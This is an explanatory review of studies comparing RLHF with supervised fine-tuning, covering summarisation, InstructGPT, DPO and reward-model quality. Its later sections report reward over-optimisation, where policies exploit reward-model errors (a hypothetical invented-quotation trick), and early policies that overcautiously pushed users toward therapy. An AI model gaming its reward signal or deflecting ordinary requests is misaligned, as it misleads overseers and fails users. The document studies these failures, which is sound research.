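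The Reddit SFT model may have done poorly on news more because its training data was narrow than because its training was supervised. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that SFT could match or exceed reinforcement learning on new variants of decision-making tasks if its training prompts were varied enough and its examples included worked reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalise better than reinforcement learning, given a carefully mixed dataset and the same budget of generated answers. Neither paper studies human preferences, so they don't overturn the news result, but they make it risky to conclude from a single SFT dataset that supervised models transfer badly.

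### What the SFT models had to learn from

The researchers wanted summaries that would convey a post to a reader who can see only the summary, but someone who adds a TL;DR to a Reddit post isn't necessarily trying to do that. The person who wrote the first-date post summarised it as "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which could easily give a stranger the wrong idea. An SFT model that imitates such summaries perfectly will be about as good as they are. This is roughly what happened, as 20% of the SFT model's summaries and 23% of the reference summaries got full marks.

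A fair test would require spending as much on SFT data as on comparisons, by paying the same raters to write good summaries. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say it would have been prohibitively expensive. On a later OpenAI project, collecting comparisons was three times as fast as collecting written summaries. At that rate, raters could have written about 21,600 summaries in the time they spent on 64,832 comparisons. The number might be higher, since Reddit summaries are short and raters in this study had to write down their interpretation of each summary before comparing.

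That later project came close to running the missing test. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had the same trained raters write summaries of book passages and compare summaries written by models. They trained three 6-billion-parameter SFT models, on a quarter, a half and all of the human-written summaries. They then applied RLHF to the first two, using about as many comparisons for each model as it had training summaries.

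| RLHF model's data | SFT model's data | Result | RLHF's rater time as a share of SFT's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 summaries and 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 summaries | About equal | 67% |
| 10,000 summaries and 10,000 comparisons | 20,000 summaries | RLHF significantly better | 67% |

The last column is calculated from the threefold difference in speed. With the smaller budget, RLHF reached the same quality in two thirds of the time, and with the larger one it also produced better summaries. SFT had diminishing returns, so after the first 5,000 to 10,000 written summaries it was better to spend raters' time on comparisons. Wu and colleagues also asked raters how good each summary was for its length, which should have limited the advantage of longer summaries.

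This is good evidence that better data wasn't the only reason RLHF did better on Reddit posts. It also suggests that the original comparison exaggerates RLHF's benefit, because the two methods could perform equally well with the same number of labels. However, book passages are harder to summarise than Reddit posts, and writing a summary of one may take longer relative to comparing two summaries, so the point at which RLHF starts to do better could be different.

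### Imitating the summaries that raters chose

Another way to equalise the data is to give supervised training the same comparisons, as Zhao and colleagues did with a 770-million-parameter SFT model about as good as the original study's 6.7-billion-parameter one. They continued training it on only the summaries that OpenAI's raters had chosen. They also had the model write eight summaries of each post and trained it to imitate the best one. A ranking model trained on the raters' comparisons picked the best.

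Their own method, SLiC-HF, also uses the worse summaries. For a better summary $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$ of the same post $x$, part of its loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \delta-\log P(y^+\mid x)+\log P(y^-\mid x)\big)$$

With $\delta = 1$, the first term raises the probability of the better summary relative to the worse one until it is $e$, or about 2.7, times as probable. A second term keeps the model close to ordinary SFT, and the method uses no reinforcement learning.

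| Training | Average words | Preferred to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit users' summaries | 24 | 45% |
| Further SFT on the summaries raters chose | 31 | 52% |
| Further SFT on the best of eight | 28 | 65% |
| SLiC-HF | 38 | 86% |

Training the model to imitate the chosen summaries helped only a little, even though it made the model's summaries much longer. One reason is that a chosen summary only has to be better than one other, and many of these came from early, weak models, so they are a poor substitute for good summaries written by trained people. Learning from the contrast between better and worse summaries worked far better. However, the ranking model also judged the results, which may have inflated the scores of the methods that relied on it. SLiC-HF's lead is also partly due to the length of its summaries.

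These results also suggest that reinforcement learning was not essential. SLiC-HF did at least as well as OpenAI's RLHF model when people compared the two. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters judged best-of-N and PPO summaries to be of similar quality when their average reward was the same.

### Raters who judged what they had taught

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different objection in *on learning to summarize*, a commentary on the paper. The raters who judged the final models appeared to be the same people who had provided the training comparisons, and a model trained on their feedback will please them more than one trained without it. On this view, the study shows that a model can learn its raters' tastes, but not that its summaries are better for anyone else.

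The objection has some force, because even new raters from the same programme would have learned to apply the researchers' standard. A result from Zhao and colleagues weakens it somewhat: raters who had no part in OpenAI's labelling also preferred the summaries of a model that had learned from OpenAI's raters. Zhao and colleagues hired raters on Mechanical Turk and showed them four summaries of each of 100 posts, with three raters per post. The raters chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best on 73% of posts, the reference on 13%, and the SFT and further-SFT summaries on 5% each. SLiC-HF also did better when Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

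The Mechanical Turk raters didn't compare OpenAI's RLHF and SFT models directly, so we can't say how large the original gap would have been if they had been the judges. In the book study, the SFT model learned from summaries written by the same raters who later judged it, so both methods could learn those raters' preferences, and RLHF still beat SFT with the larger budget.

### What the result says about reliable raters

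Random mistakes by the judges can't explain RLHF's win, because they make a real difference look smaller. The earlier estimate was that raters who agree on 73% of pairs are each right about 84% of the time. At that accuracy, the small RLHF model's 61% win rate would correspond to a true rate of about 66%, and the large SFT model's 43% to about 40%, so the gap between them would be 26 points instead of 18. If the raters share a preference, such as for longer summaries, that could produce a gap without any real improvement, so the length control and the outside raters matter more here than the agreement rate.

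The study also doesn't show how much of the gain depended on reliable raters. Agreement was fairly high and the gain was large, but Stiennon et al. didn't train a second policy on labels from less reliable raters. When they tried filtering labels, they measured only the reward model's accuracy, not the quality of the final summaries.

Comparing this study with the 2019 project can't isolate the effect of rater reliability. The 2019 raters agreed less with the researchers, and the model mostly copied from the source text, but the later study also used much larger models and changed the training algorithm. In the comments on nostalgebraist's post, one reader credits the improvement to better labels and larger models together, and another suspects that larger models needed fewer labels to learn what people liked. A team would have to separate these explanations by training otherwise identical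 policies on labels from more and less reliable raters, then having people outside both groups judge the summaries.

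## What did Bai et al. compare, and what have fairer supervised baselines shown?

Bai et al. found that their RLHF models clearly beat the models they started from. Those starting models were context-distilled rather than SFT models, so the result is not further evidence that RLHF outperforms supervised training. The researchers note that their method, unlike InstructGPT's, has no supervised stage.

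### A baseline made from a prompt

For the distillation, the researchers put their prompt of assistant dialogues in front of other text. Half of this text was ordinary pretraining data, and half was questions from Stack Exchange, each with a top-rated answer in the assistant's role. They ran a 52-billion-parameter model on the prompted text and recorded its 50 most likely next tokens at every position, with their probabilities. They then trained each model to make the same predictions without the prompt.

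Context distillation looks a little like SFT here because people wrote the Stack Exchange answers, but it trains a model to match the prompted model's next-word probabilities rather than to produce the answer's actual next word. The largest distilled model performed much like the same model with the prompt in place. The smaller ones may have done better than they would have with the prompt alone, because they learned from the largest model's predictions.

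The raters' comparisons came in three batches, each with answers from better models.

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-N sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, retrained about weekly | 22,000 | none |

In the helpfulness conversations, raters asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest answer at each turn. In the red-teaming conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. The reward model then learned to prefer the less harmful one.

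The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. To compare two models, they had raters chat with both at once and choose between their answers at every turn. They then converted these choices into Elo ratings.

Raters preferred the RLHF models. RLHF even helped models less than a fiftieth the size of the largest, which is a little surprising because nearly all the training comparisons were between answers from 52-billion-parameter models. The ratings of RLHF and context-distilled models rose roughly in parallel with model size, so RLHF added a similar number of Elo points across much of the range. Bai and colleagues conclude that RLHF improved helpfulness and harmlessness far more than making the models bigger did. Models trained only on helpfulness data were the most helpful, but raters could provoke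 them into harmful answers much more easily.

Turning off top-p sampling may have put the context-distilled baseline at a disadvantage. Top-p sampling makes a model choose each word from only its most probable candidates, which keeps out odd choices. The RLHF models gave better answers without it, so the researchers turned it off for every model, but the context-distilled models may have needed it more. In an earlier test that used top-p sampling, the ratings of similar prompted models were further apart, and the researchers think the change in sampling is the main reason.

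### Fresh comparisons from better models

The final RLHF models, which also learned from the weekly batches, beat those trained only on the first two batches. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly batches, because the final models had about 20% more data, better training settings and a reward model that could process longer conversations.

The researchers therefore ran a controlled test on helpfulness. They trained one 52-billion-parameter policy using the 44,000 comparisons from the first batch and another using about 15,000 from each of the three batches. The settings and total amount of data were the same. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on all three batches.

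This shows that the mixture was better, but not that the weekly RLHF comparisons alone caused the improvement, because another third of the mixture came from best-of-N sampling. Bai and colleagues also warn that their raters probably improved during the project, which would make the later comparisons more reliable as well as fresher. Separating these explanations would require the same raters to label old and new answers in the same week.

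### Hired writers

Bai and colleagues also hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant. For each prompt, they generated 17 answers from a model and showed raters the one that the reward model ranked in the middle. Raters preferred the final helpful and harmless model to the writers 56% of the time, or 57% in the paper's summary. They preferred the helpfulness-only model to the writers 51% of the time, although raters in the main tests had found it more helpful than the helpful and harmless model.

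Bai et al. caution that many of the prompts were "softball questions" and doubt that anyone would get much practical value from such conversations. The writers' answers also weren't always strong. One writer, asked to explain fracking, admitted to not knowing exactly how it works and gave two sentences about its harms, while the model described the method and the arguments on both sides. The model made small mistakes about the origin of the word "gaol" that most readers wouldn't notice, which Bai et al. take as a sign that human feedback stops correcting errors once they become subtle enough.

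This is the closest the study comes to a supervised baseline, since an SFT model would be trained on answers like these. A model that imitated the writers perfectly would have nearly tied with RLHF in this test. A real SFT model would imitate them imperfectly but can also average out one writer's lapses, so it is hard to say how well it would have done.

### Effects on benchmarks

Bai et al. also tested whether RLHF made the models worse at other tasks, this time comparing them with plain language models. On benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense and story completion, RLHF lowered the scores of small models. When the prompt contained no worked examples, it raised the scores of the two largest models on every benchmark except TriviaQA. When the prompt included examples, the large models scored about the same with and without RLHF.

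This pattern suggests that RLHF mostly helped large models understand what they were being asked to do, rather than giving them new knowledge, and that examples in the prompt would have helped in the same way. The coding results suggest the same. RLHF raised the largest code model's scores on a programming benchmark even though the raters' conversations contained little code, but putting a few examples in the original code model's prompt raised its scores slightly more.

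It is less clear why small models got worse. Bai and colleagues suggest that comparisons between answers from 52-billion-parameter models may have suited large models better. They also warn that anyone who studied only small models could wrongly conclude that this kind of training always makes models somewhat less capable.

### Why did such noisy labels help?

The raters behind these gains agreed with the researchers on only about 63% of pairs. If every pair has a correct answer and raters and researchers make independent mistakes at the same rate, each group is right about 75% of the time. By the earlier formula for flipped labels, each rater's label would then be worth about 0.26 of a perfect one, so the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons would be worth about 31,000 perfect ones, which is still a lot of data.

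The final judges also came from the same crowd as the training labels, so shared tastes could have inflated RLHF's lead. Suppose raters prefer the RLHF model's answer 75% of the time, and researchers agree with 63% of the raters' choices whichever model they favour. The researchers would then prefer the RLHF model

$$0.63 \times 0.75 + 0.37 \times 0.25 \approx 0.565$$

or 56.5% of the time. RLHF would still win, but by much less. The true difference is probably smaller than this, because answers from a good and a bad model are easier to tell apart than the test pairs behind the 63%. The researchers could have measured it by judging a few hundred of the final comparisons themselves.

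### InstructGPT's supervised baseline

A fairer test needs an SFT model trained on answers that people tried to write well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built one for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the contractors' written answers to some 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked four to nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a 6-billion-parameter reward model, then applied RLHF to SFT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

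They gave the SFT models a good chance in the comparison. They trained these models for 16 passes over the data because raters preferred the results, even though the models' predictions of held-out answers had started to get worse well before then. They also chose the final versions by their reward model scores.

The prompts for the final tests came from customers whose requests weren't in the training data. At each model size, raters liked plain GPT-3 least, GPT-3 prompted with examples more, SFT models more still, and RLHF models most. The table gives the win rates the paper reports for direct comparisons between models. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions.

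| Comparison, at 175 billion parameters | Win rate of the first model |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT against SFT | 73.4% ± 2 |
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 with examples | 71% ± 4 |
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 78% ± 4 |
| InstructGPT against GPT-3 trained on T0 | 79% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN against SFT | 29.8% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 against SFT | 26.8% ± 2 |

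The smallest InstructGPT model also beat plain GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. But that result compares RLHF with no fine-tuning, so the 73.4% is the relevant figure here.

The win rates aren't fully consistent. If InstructGPT beats the FLAN model 78% of the time and the FLAN model beats SFT 29.8% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that InstructGPT beats SFT only about 60% of the time. The same calculation with T0 gives 58%. Both predictions are more than 10 points below the result of the direct comparison, which is better evidence. The earlier estimates for the summarisation models were also made through a shared opponent, the human-written references, so they could be off by as much.

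The two public collections also show how much an SFT model depends on its data. Training on a million examples of public tasks gave worse results than training on answers to 13,000 prompts, probably because the public tasks were unlike what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. When an SFT model is weak, the cause may therefore be poor examples more than any limit of imitation.

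As in the other studies, the main judges had supplied the training labels. But here they had also written the SFT demonstrations, so both methods could learn their tastes. Ouyang and colleagues then brought in raters who had produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. These new raters ranked the models in much the same order. They agreed with each other on 77.3% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for the original raters, so the screening test doesn't seem to have made raters more consistent. Raters put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests, so the RLHF models did well under a somewhat different standard from the one they were trained on.

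However, the RLHF model used more human work than the SFT model, because it had the same demonstrations plus rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields 6 comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so those prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The study shows that adding comparisons to 13,000 demonstrations helped a great deal, but not whether spending the same hours on more demonstrations would have helped as much.

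### Dividing a fixed budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) fixed the total number of training examples and varied the share used for SFT. The rest were preference pairs, which they used for DPO. The totals ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and the more than 1,000 training runs covered summaries, helpfulness, instruction following and school maths, mostly with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

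With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With more, it was better to combine SFT with preference training, using a larger share of preference data as the total grew. On summaries, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. The larger set had 13,750 more demonstrations and 1,250 more preference pairs, so the extra demonstrations helped very little.

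For summaries, this may again be because the demonstrations were Reddit users' own summaries, while Stiennon and colleagues' trained raters provided the preferences. GPT-4o, not people, judged the summaries and the helpfulness answers.

The maths results are more favourable to SFT. The SFT model learned from solutions written by GPT-4o, a capable model, and even the best mixture of SFT and preferences was only modestly better than SFT alone. Without SFT, the base model often answered in a single word or phrase, and training on 10,000 preference pairs didn't teach it to set out its working in the required format. Using less than a tenth of the budget for SFT before preference training improved results on maths and similar benchmarks by 15–20%. Preference training can only favour good answers that the model sometimes gives or the pairs already contain, and a few demonstrations seem to be an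 efficient way to teach a new format.

The same number of demonstrations and preferences can cost different amounts. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each written solution from GPT-4o and $0.0011 for each preference. For human work, they cite $0.50 to $1.00 for a written answer and $0.67 for a preference. They give the cost ratio as between 2:1 and 1:1, but these figures work out to between 1.5:1 and 0.75:1, and they come from unrelated projects. On OpenAI's book project, raters could compare three times as fast as they could write. The case for preferences gets stronger as the relative cost of writing rises. When the researchers varied the prices, more SFT helped only with small budgets or when a demonstration cost much less than a preference.

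The exact split between SFT and RL may not matter much. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, ran similar experiments with budgets of up to 15,000 examples and models of up to 14 billion parameters. On most tasks, the splits that scored within 10% of the best one covered 55–75% of the range from all SFT to no SFT. Splits that worked for a small model usually worked for a larger one too, so a team can use a small model to find a reasonable split with less compute.

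A 10% tolerance is generous, though. If the best split scores 70, one that scores 63 still counts as near-optimal, and that gap could be larger than the whole benefit of adding preferences. Larger models had a wider range of near-optimal splits, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this could be only because 10% of a higher best score is a larger margin. They also scored summaries with ROUGE, which tends to favour SFT, instead of using human ratings.

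### Why learning to judge first might help

The usual explanation for RLHF's advantage is that people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends RLHF in these cases, and adds that reinforcement learning lets a model try answers that aren't in the human data.

This explains why comparisons are useful, but not why a team should train a separate reward model on them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that a reward model can't contain more information about the raters than the labels it learned from, and that sampling new answers from the policy adds no human judgments. DPO, which trains the policy directly on the labels, should therefore do just as well. DPO in effect uses the probability of an answer as its score. They prove that DPO and training with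 a separate reward model produce the same policy under ideal conditions, where the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of scores and training finds the best solution in both cases.

In practice, Swamy and colleagues found a difference when they trained the open Pythia models on the summarisation data from Stiennon and colleagues. They trained one version of each model with DPO directly on the raters' pairs. For the other, they first trained a reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Both versions started from the same SFT model. With GPT-4o as the judge, the version trained with a reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used only a fraction of the human data.

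The researchers ruled out some simple explanations. Both versions took the same number of training steps, and almost tripling the number of prompts barely helped. The important difference seems to be that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model may need only a fairly simple rule, such as "covers the main points without inventing any", which it can learn from limited data. Reinforcement learning then looks only for policies that do well under that rule, while DPO has to learn the much more complicated task of writing good summaries directly from the pairs.

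If this is right, a small reward model should be good enough to score a large policy's outputs. This held in best-of-N sampling, where a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of equal size, and a larger one did no better.

The advantage should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, and the gain from the reward model fell to about 1 point. When they replaced the raters' preferences with ROUGE scores, the gain disappeared. The ROUGE test is less convincing than it looks because predicting those scores requires the human-written reference, which the reward model isn't given. A reward model that can't learn the standard wouldn't help under any theory. The two-word test doesn't have this problem, but such short summaries leave little room for one policy to be better than another.

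These experiments compare two ways of using the same preferences after the same SFT, so they don't show that preferences are better than more demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues cite similar findings for demonstrations, where researchers trained a judge on the examples and then trained a policy against it. Some of RLHF's advantage over SFT might therefore come from learning a judge first, whatever kind of data people supply. Their account may also help explain how a reward model could learn from Anthropic's noisy labels. If a simple rule captures most of what raters want, a reward model can find it even when many individual labels are wrong.

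Larger models may benefit more from learning through comparisons. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses pairwise comparisons to reward a model's writing on tasks with no checkable answer. The trained model's win rate over the original rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. However, the original is a weak baseline, and SFT's gains might also have grown with model size.

Whether a separate reward model works better than DPO can depend on the models' limits and the amount of data. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) describes tests with a 774-million-parameter model and a known reward function. RLHF did better when the reward model could represent that function but the policy was limited, while DPO did better when the reward model was too limited. Learning a separate reward model also worked better when data were scarce, in tests with 1,000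 to 9,000 examples.

When raters disagree, a reward model that gives each answer a single score can be unable to represent their majority preferences. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a model that compares two answers directly, without scoring each one, might work better. DPO wouldn't solve this problem, because it relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula.

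## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

A more accurate reward model usually produces a better policy, but not always. Test accuracy is an average over ordinary pairs of answers, while RLHF moves the policy towards the answers that the reward model scores highest. Raters have labelled few such answers, so the reward model is more likely to be wrong about them.

Suppose one answer in a thousand uses a trick that the reward model badly overrates, such as an invented quotation, and the model ranks all other answers correctly. Only about one test pair in 500 compares such an answer with an ordinary one, so the model's accuracy is about 99.8%. If trick answers score highest, best-of-N sampling selects one for 1.6% of prompts when N is 16, but for 63% when N is 1,000. Reinforcement learning can produce them even more often. If trick answers score 1 point above the rest, which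 all score about the same, the best policy under the KL penalty gives one 13% of the time when the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.2 and 96% when $\beta$ is 0.1.

### Training too hard on the scores

Stiennon and colleagues saw something like this when they trained policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and had raters compare each policy's summaries with the human-written references. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, raters preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually people liked the summaries less as their scores rose. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The study includes samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, compared with 14 for the finished larger policy.

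A much more accurate measure of quality can be optimised further before the summaries get worse. The researchers also used best-of-N sampling to pick summaries by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap. ROUGE agreed with raters on only about 57% of pairs from the SFT models, a much lower rate than the reward models achieved. Summary quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with any reward model, and at a much lower level.

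Bai and colleagues looked for over-optimisation without collecting new human labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first model and scored the policies' answers with both. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave the policy a higher average score than the second did, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first half of the data. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly under a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

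As Bai and colleagues acknowledge, this test can miss errors that both halves share. A liking for answers with dead links would be one.

The final models' Elo ratings, based on crowdworkers' choices, rose during training, but by less than the reward model had predicted. Part of the gap arose because the predictions and the ratings came from different kinds of conversations. During training, the policy added one answer to a conversation that other models had written, while in the live tests the competing models wrote every answer. Using the reward model to score the live conversations instead closed a significant part of the gap.

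Another possible cause is that score gaps don't add up, as happens with flipped labels. But the result barely changed when the researchers recalculated the Elo ratings using only the reward model's choices, not the size of its scores. Much of the remaining gap therefore arose because the reward model chose different answers from the raters, not because it exaggerated how much better those answers were.

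In one obvious case of over-optimisation, many early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Raters in the red-teaming conversations had chosen the more harmful of two answers, so the reward model learned what to avoid but had few examples of a thoughtful response to a difficult request. The policies' harmlessness scores reached the top of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores could still rise. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. More accurate labels on the same data would probably have helped less, because there were too few good answers to compare.

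### Accurate scores that barely differ

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | True quality | Flat reward model | Spread-out reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

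The flat model ranks all three pairs correctly. The spread-out model puts the bad answer above the middling one, so its accuracy is 67%. If the policy has one adjustable number per answer, true quality $g$ at first improves at the rate

$$\sum_i \pi_i^2\,(g_i-\bar g)(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, $r_i$ is its score, and bars mark the policy's averages. This comes to 0.0011 for the flat model and 0.028 for the spread-out one, which therefore improves the policy 25 times as fast. It also leads to the right place in the end, because it still scores the best answer highest.

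A developer could fix this example by multiplying the flat scores by 50. Multiplying doesn't help when a reward model uses most of its range on answers the policy rarely writes, such as when it scores gibberish at −10 and every fluent answer close to 2. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this problem using reward variance, a measure of how much the scores differ among the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is.

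They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a strong public reward model as the ground truth in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the ground-truth scores into a narrower range without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale.

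| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, an imperfect reward model worked better than the ground truth. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

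After one pass, the policy's true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models, one of which the researchers had deliberately flattened, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship depends on which reward models one compares.

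In the table, the reward model trained only on the dataset's answers, which came from other models, was the most accurate of the five on that dataset and the least accurate on the policy's own answers. Reward models with this pattern improved the policy poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation, so a developer who picked the one with the highest accuracy on the dataset would have made a bad choice.

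High variance in a reward model's scores isn't enough to produce a better policy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance one raised its own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much. Which reward model worked best also depended on the policy, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's answers but nearly equal scores to another's.

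Even two reward models with the same accuracy and spread can lead to different policies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ranking accuracy is too coarse because it treats every departure from the true reward as harmful. In the three-answer example, a reward model that swapped the best and middling answers would also be 67% accurate, but it would train the policy to prefer the middling answer.

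### When accuracy did predict the result

Frick and colleagues found a much more encouraging relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces. They tested reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena and also used nine of them to train Llama 3.1 8B. Each reward model scored 16 of the language model's answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The top-scoring answer became the chosen one, and an answer picked at random from the ranking became the rejected one. The researchers used DPO to train a separate version of the language model on each reward model's pairs, then put the versions on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

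A reward model's accuracy on the earlier Arena votes was the best predictor of how well the trained models did. The researchers report a correlation of 0.77, which rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to each reward model's weakest subjects. They suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any one subject. How well a reward model ranked whole language models against each other barely predicted the trained models' performance.

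With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also tried many measures, so the best one's correlation may be partly due to luck. The differences they tried to predict were small. The best version led the original language model by 38 Elo points, a 55% win rate, and four of the nine versions scored slightly below the original. The reward model with 340 billion parameters produced the lowest-rated version.

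These results are consistent with those of Razin and colleagues, because DPO used the scores only to choose pairs. Squeezing the scores together without changing their order would have produced the same pairs, so a perfectly accurate reward model with tiny gaps between scores would have worked as well as the ground truth. The size of the gaps doesn't matter in best-of-N sampling either, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for that method. Frick and colleagues also trained on a fixed set of answers, which gave the policy less opportunity to find new ways to score highly. They warn that PPO may need a reward model with different qualities, and that they tested only one language model.

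The choice of test pairs mattered here too. Scores on the older benchmark RewardBench correlated negatively with the final results. However, *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that, across 17 reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated at 0.94 with accuracy on the Arena votes. Frick and colleagues had deliberately chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, and small differences among high scorers may be a poor guide to which is better.

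Arena users supplied both the test votes and the final judgements, so a reward model's accuracy could have predicted the policy's success partly because it reflected how well the reward model had learned those users' taste in style. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final ratings for style, the correlations fell slightly for measures based on human votes and didn't change for tests with checkable answers.

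### Label noise and over-optimisation

Noisy labels could make over-optimisation worse by adding errors to the reward model that the policy can exploit. Two 2023 studies with simulated raters give some evidence of this.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, wanted a cheap substitute for human raters. Their first attempt, GPT-4 with a single prompt, agreed with people on 65% of pairs, about as often as people agreed with each other (66%). But its labels varied less than human labels, and experiments that used them gave qualitatively different results from those that used human feedback, especially on over-optimisation. The researchers then built 13 simulated raters from different models and prompts, and flipped 25% of the labels at random. Training with these raters reproduced the over-optimisation seen with human feedback.

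By the earlier formula, the 10,000 comparisons in AlpacaFarm, with a quarter of their labels flipped, would be about as informative as 2,500 clean ones. That might explain why over-optimisation appeared. But Dubois and colleagues introduced the flips and the variety of raters at the same time, so the flips may not be the whole cause.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared training with and without flipped labels. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the "gold" standard and labelled pairs of answers from a smaller policy. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on about 46,000 prompts, either with the gold labels or with 25% of them reversed. They then optimised the policy against the small reward models and tracked the score the gold model gave it.

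They chose 25% because human raters disagree about that often, but flipping 25% of labels simulates more disagreement than that. If two raters each reverse a quarter of their labels independently, they agree on only 62.5% of pairs. Raters who disagree on 25% of pairs would each be wrong on about 15%. The noise in this experiment is therefore closer to what the 63% agreement between Anthropic's raters and researchers implies than to the noise in the summarisation study.

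The proposed remedy was an ensemble of five reward models trained on the same labels with different random starting points and data orders. For example, the models might each give an ordinary answer 1.5 points, but give a suspicious one 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 6.0. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine such scores.

- The average gives the suspicious answer 2.0, so it wins.
- The lowest score gives it 0.9, so it loses.
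- The average minus half the variance gives it about 0, so it loses by more.

With clean labels, all three methods prevented over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling, even when N was 12,500. With noisy labels, the two cautious methods still prevented it, but plain averaging did not. The five reward models also disagreed much more from the start when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, although these percentages depend on where the gold score's zero is set.

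PPO also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation with a conservative ensemble of reward models. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the policy was noticeably worse. Ensembles still helped with larger reward models or more data.

A full ensemble takes a lot of memory because every member is a complete network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces it with one shared network that has three output layers. In a test with PPO, this design reached a gold score similar to that of three full reward models, while an ordinary reward model led to over-optimisation.

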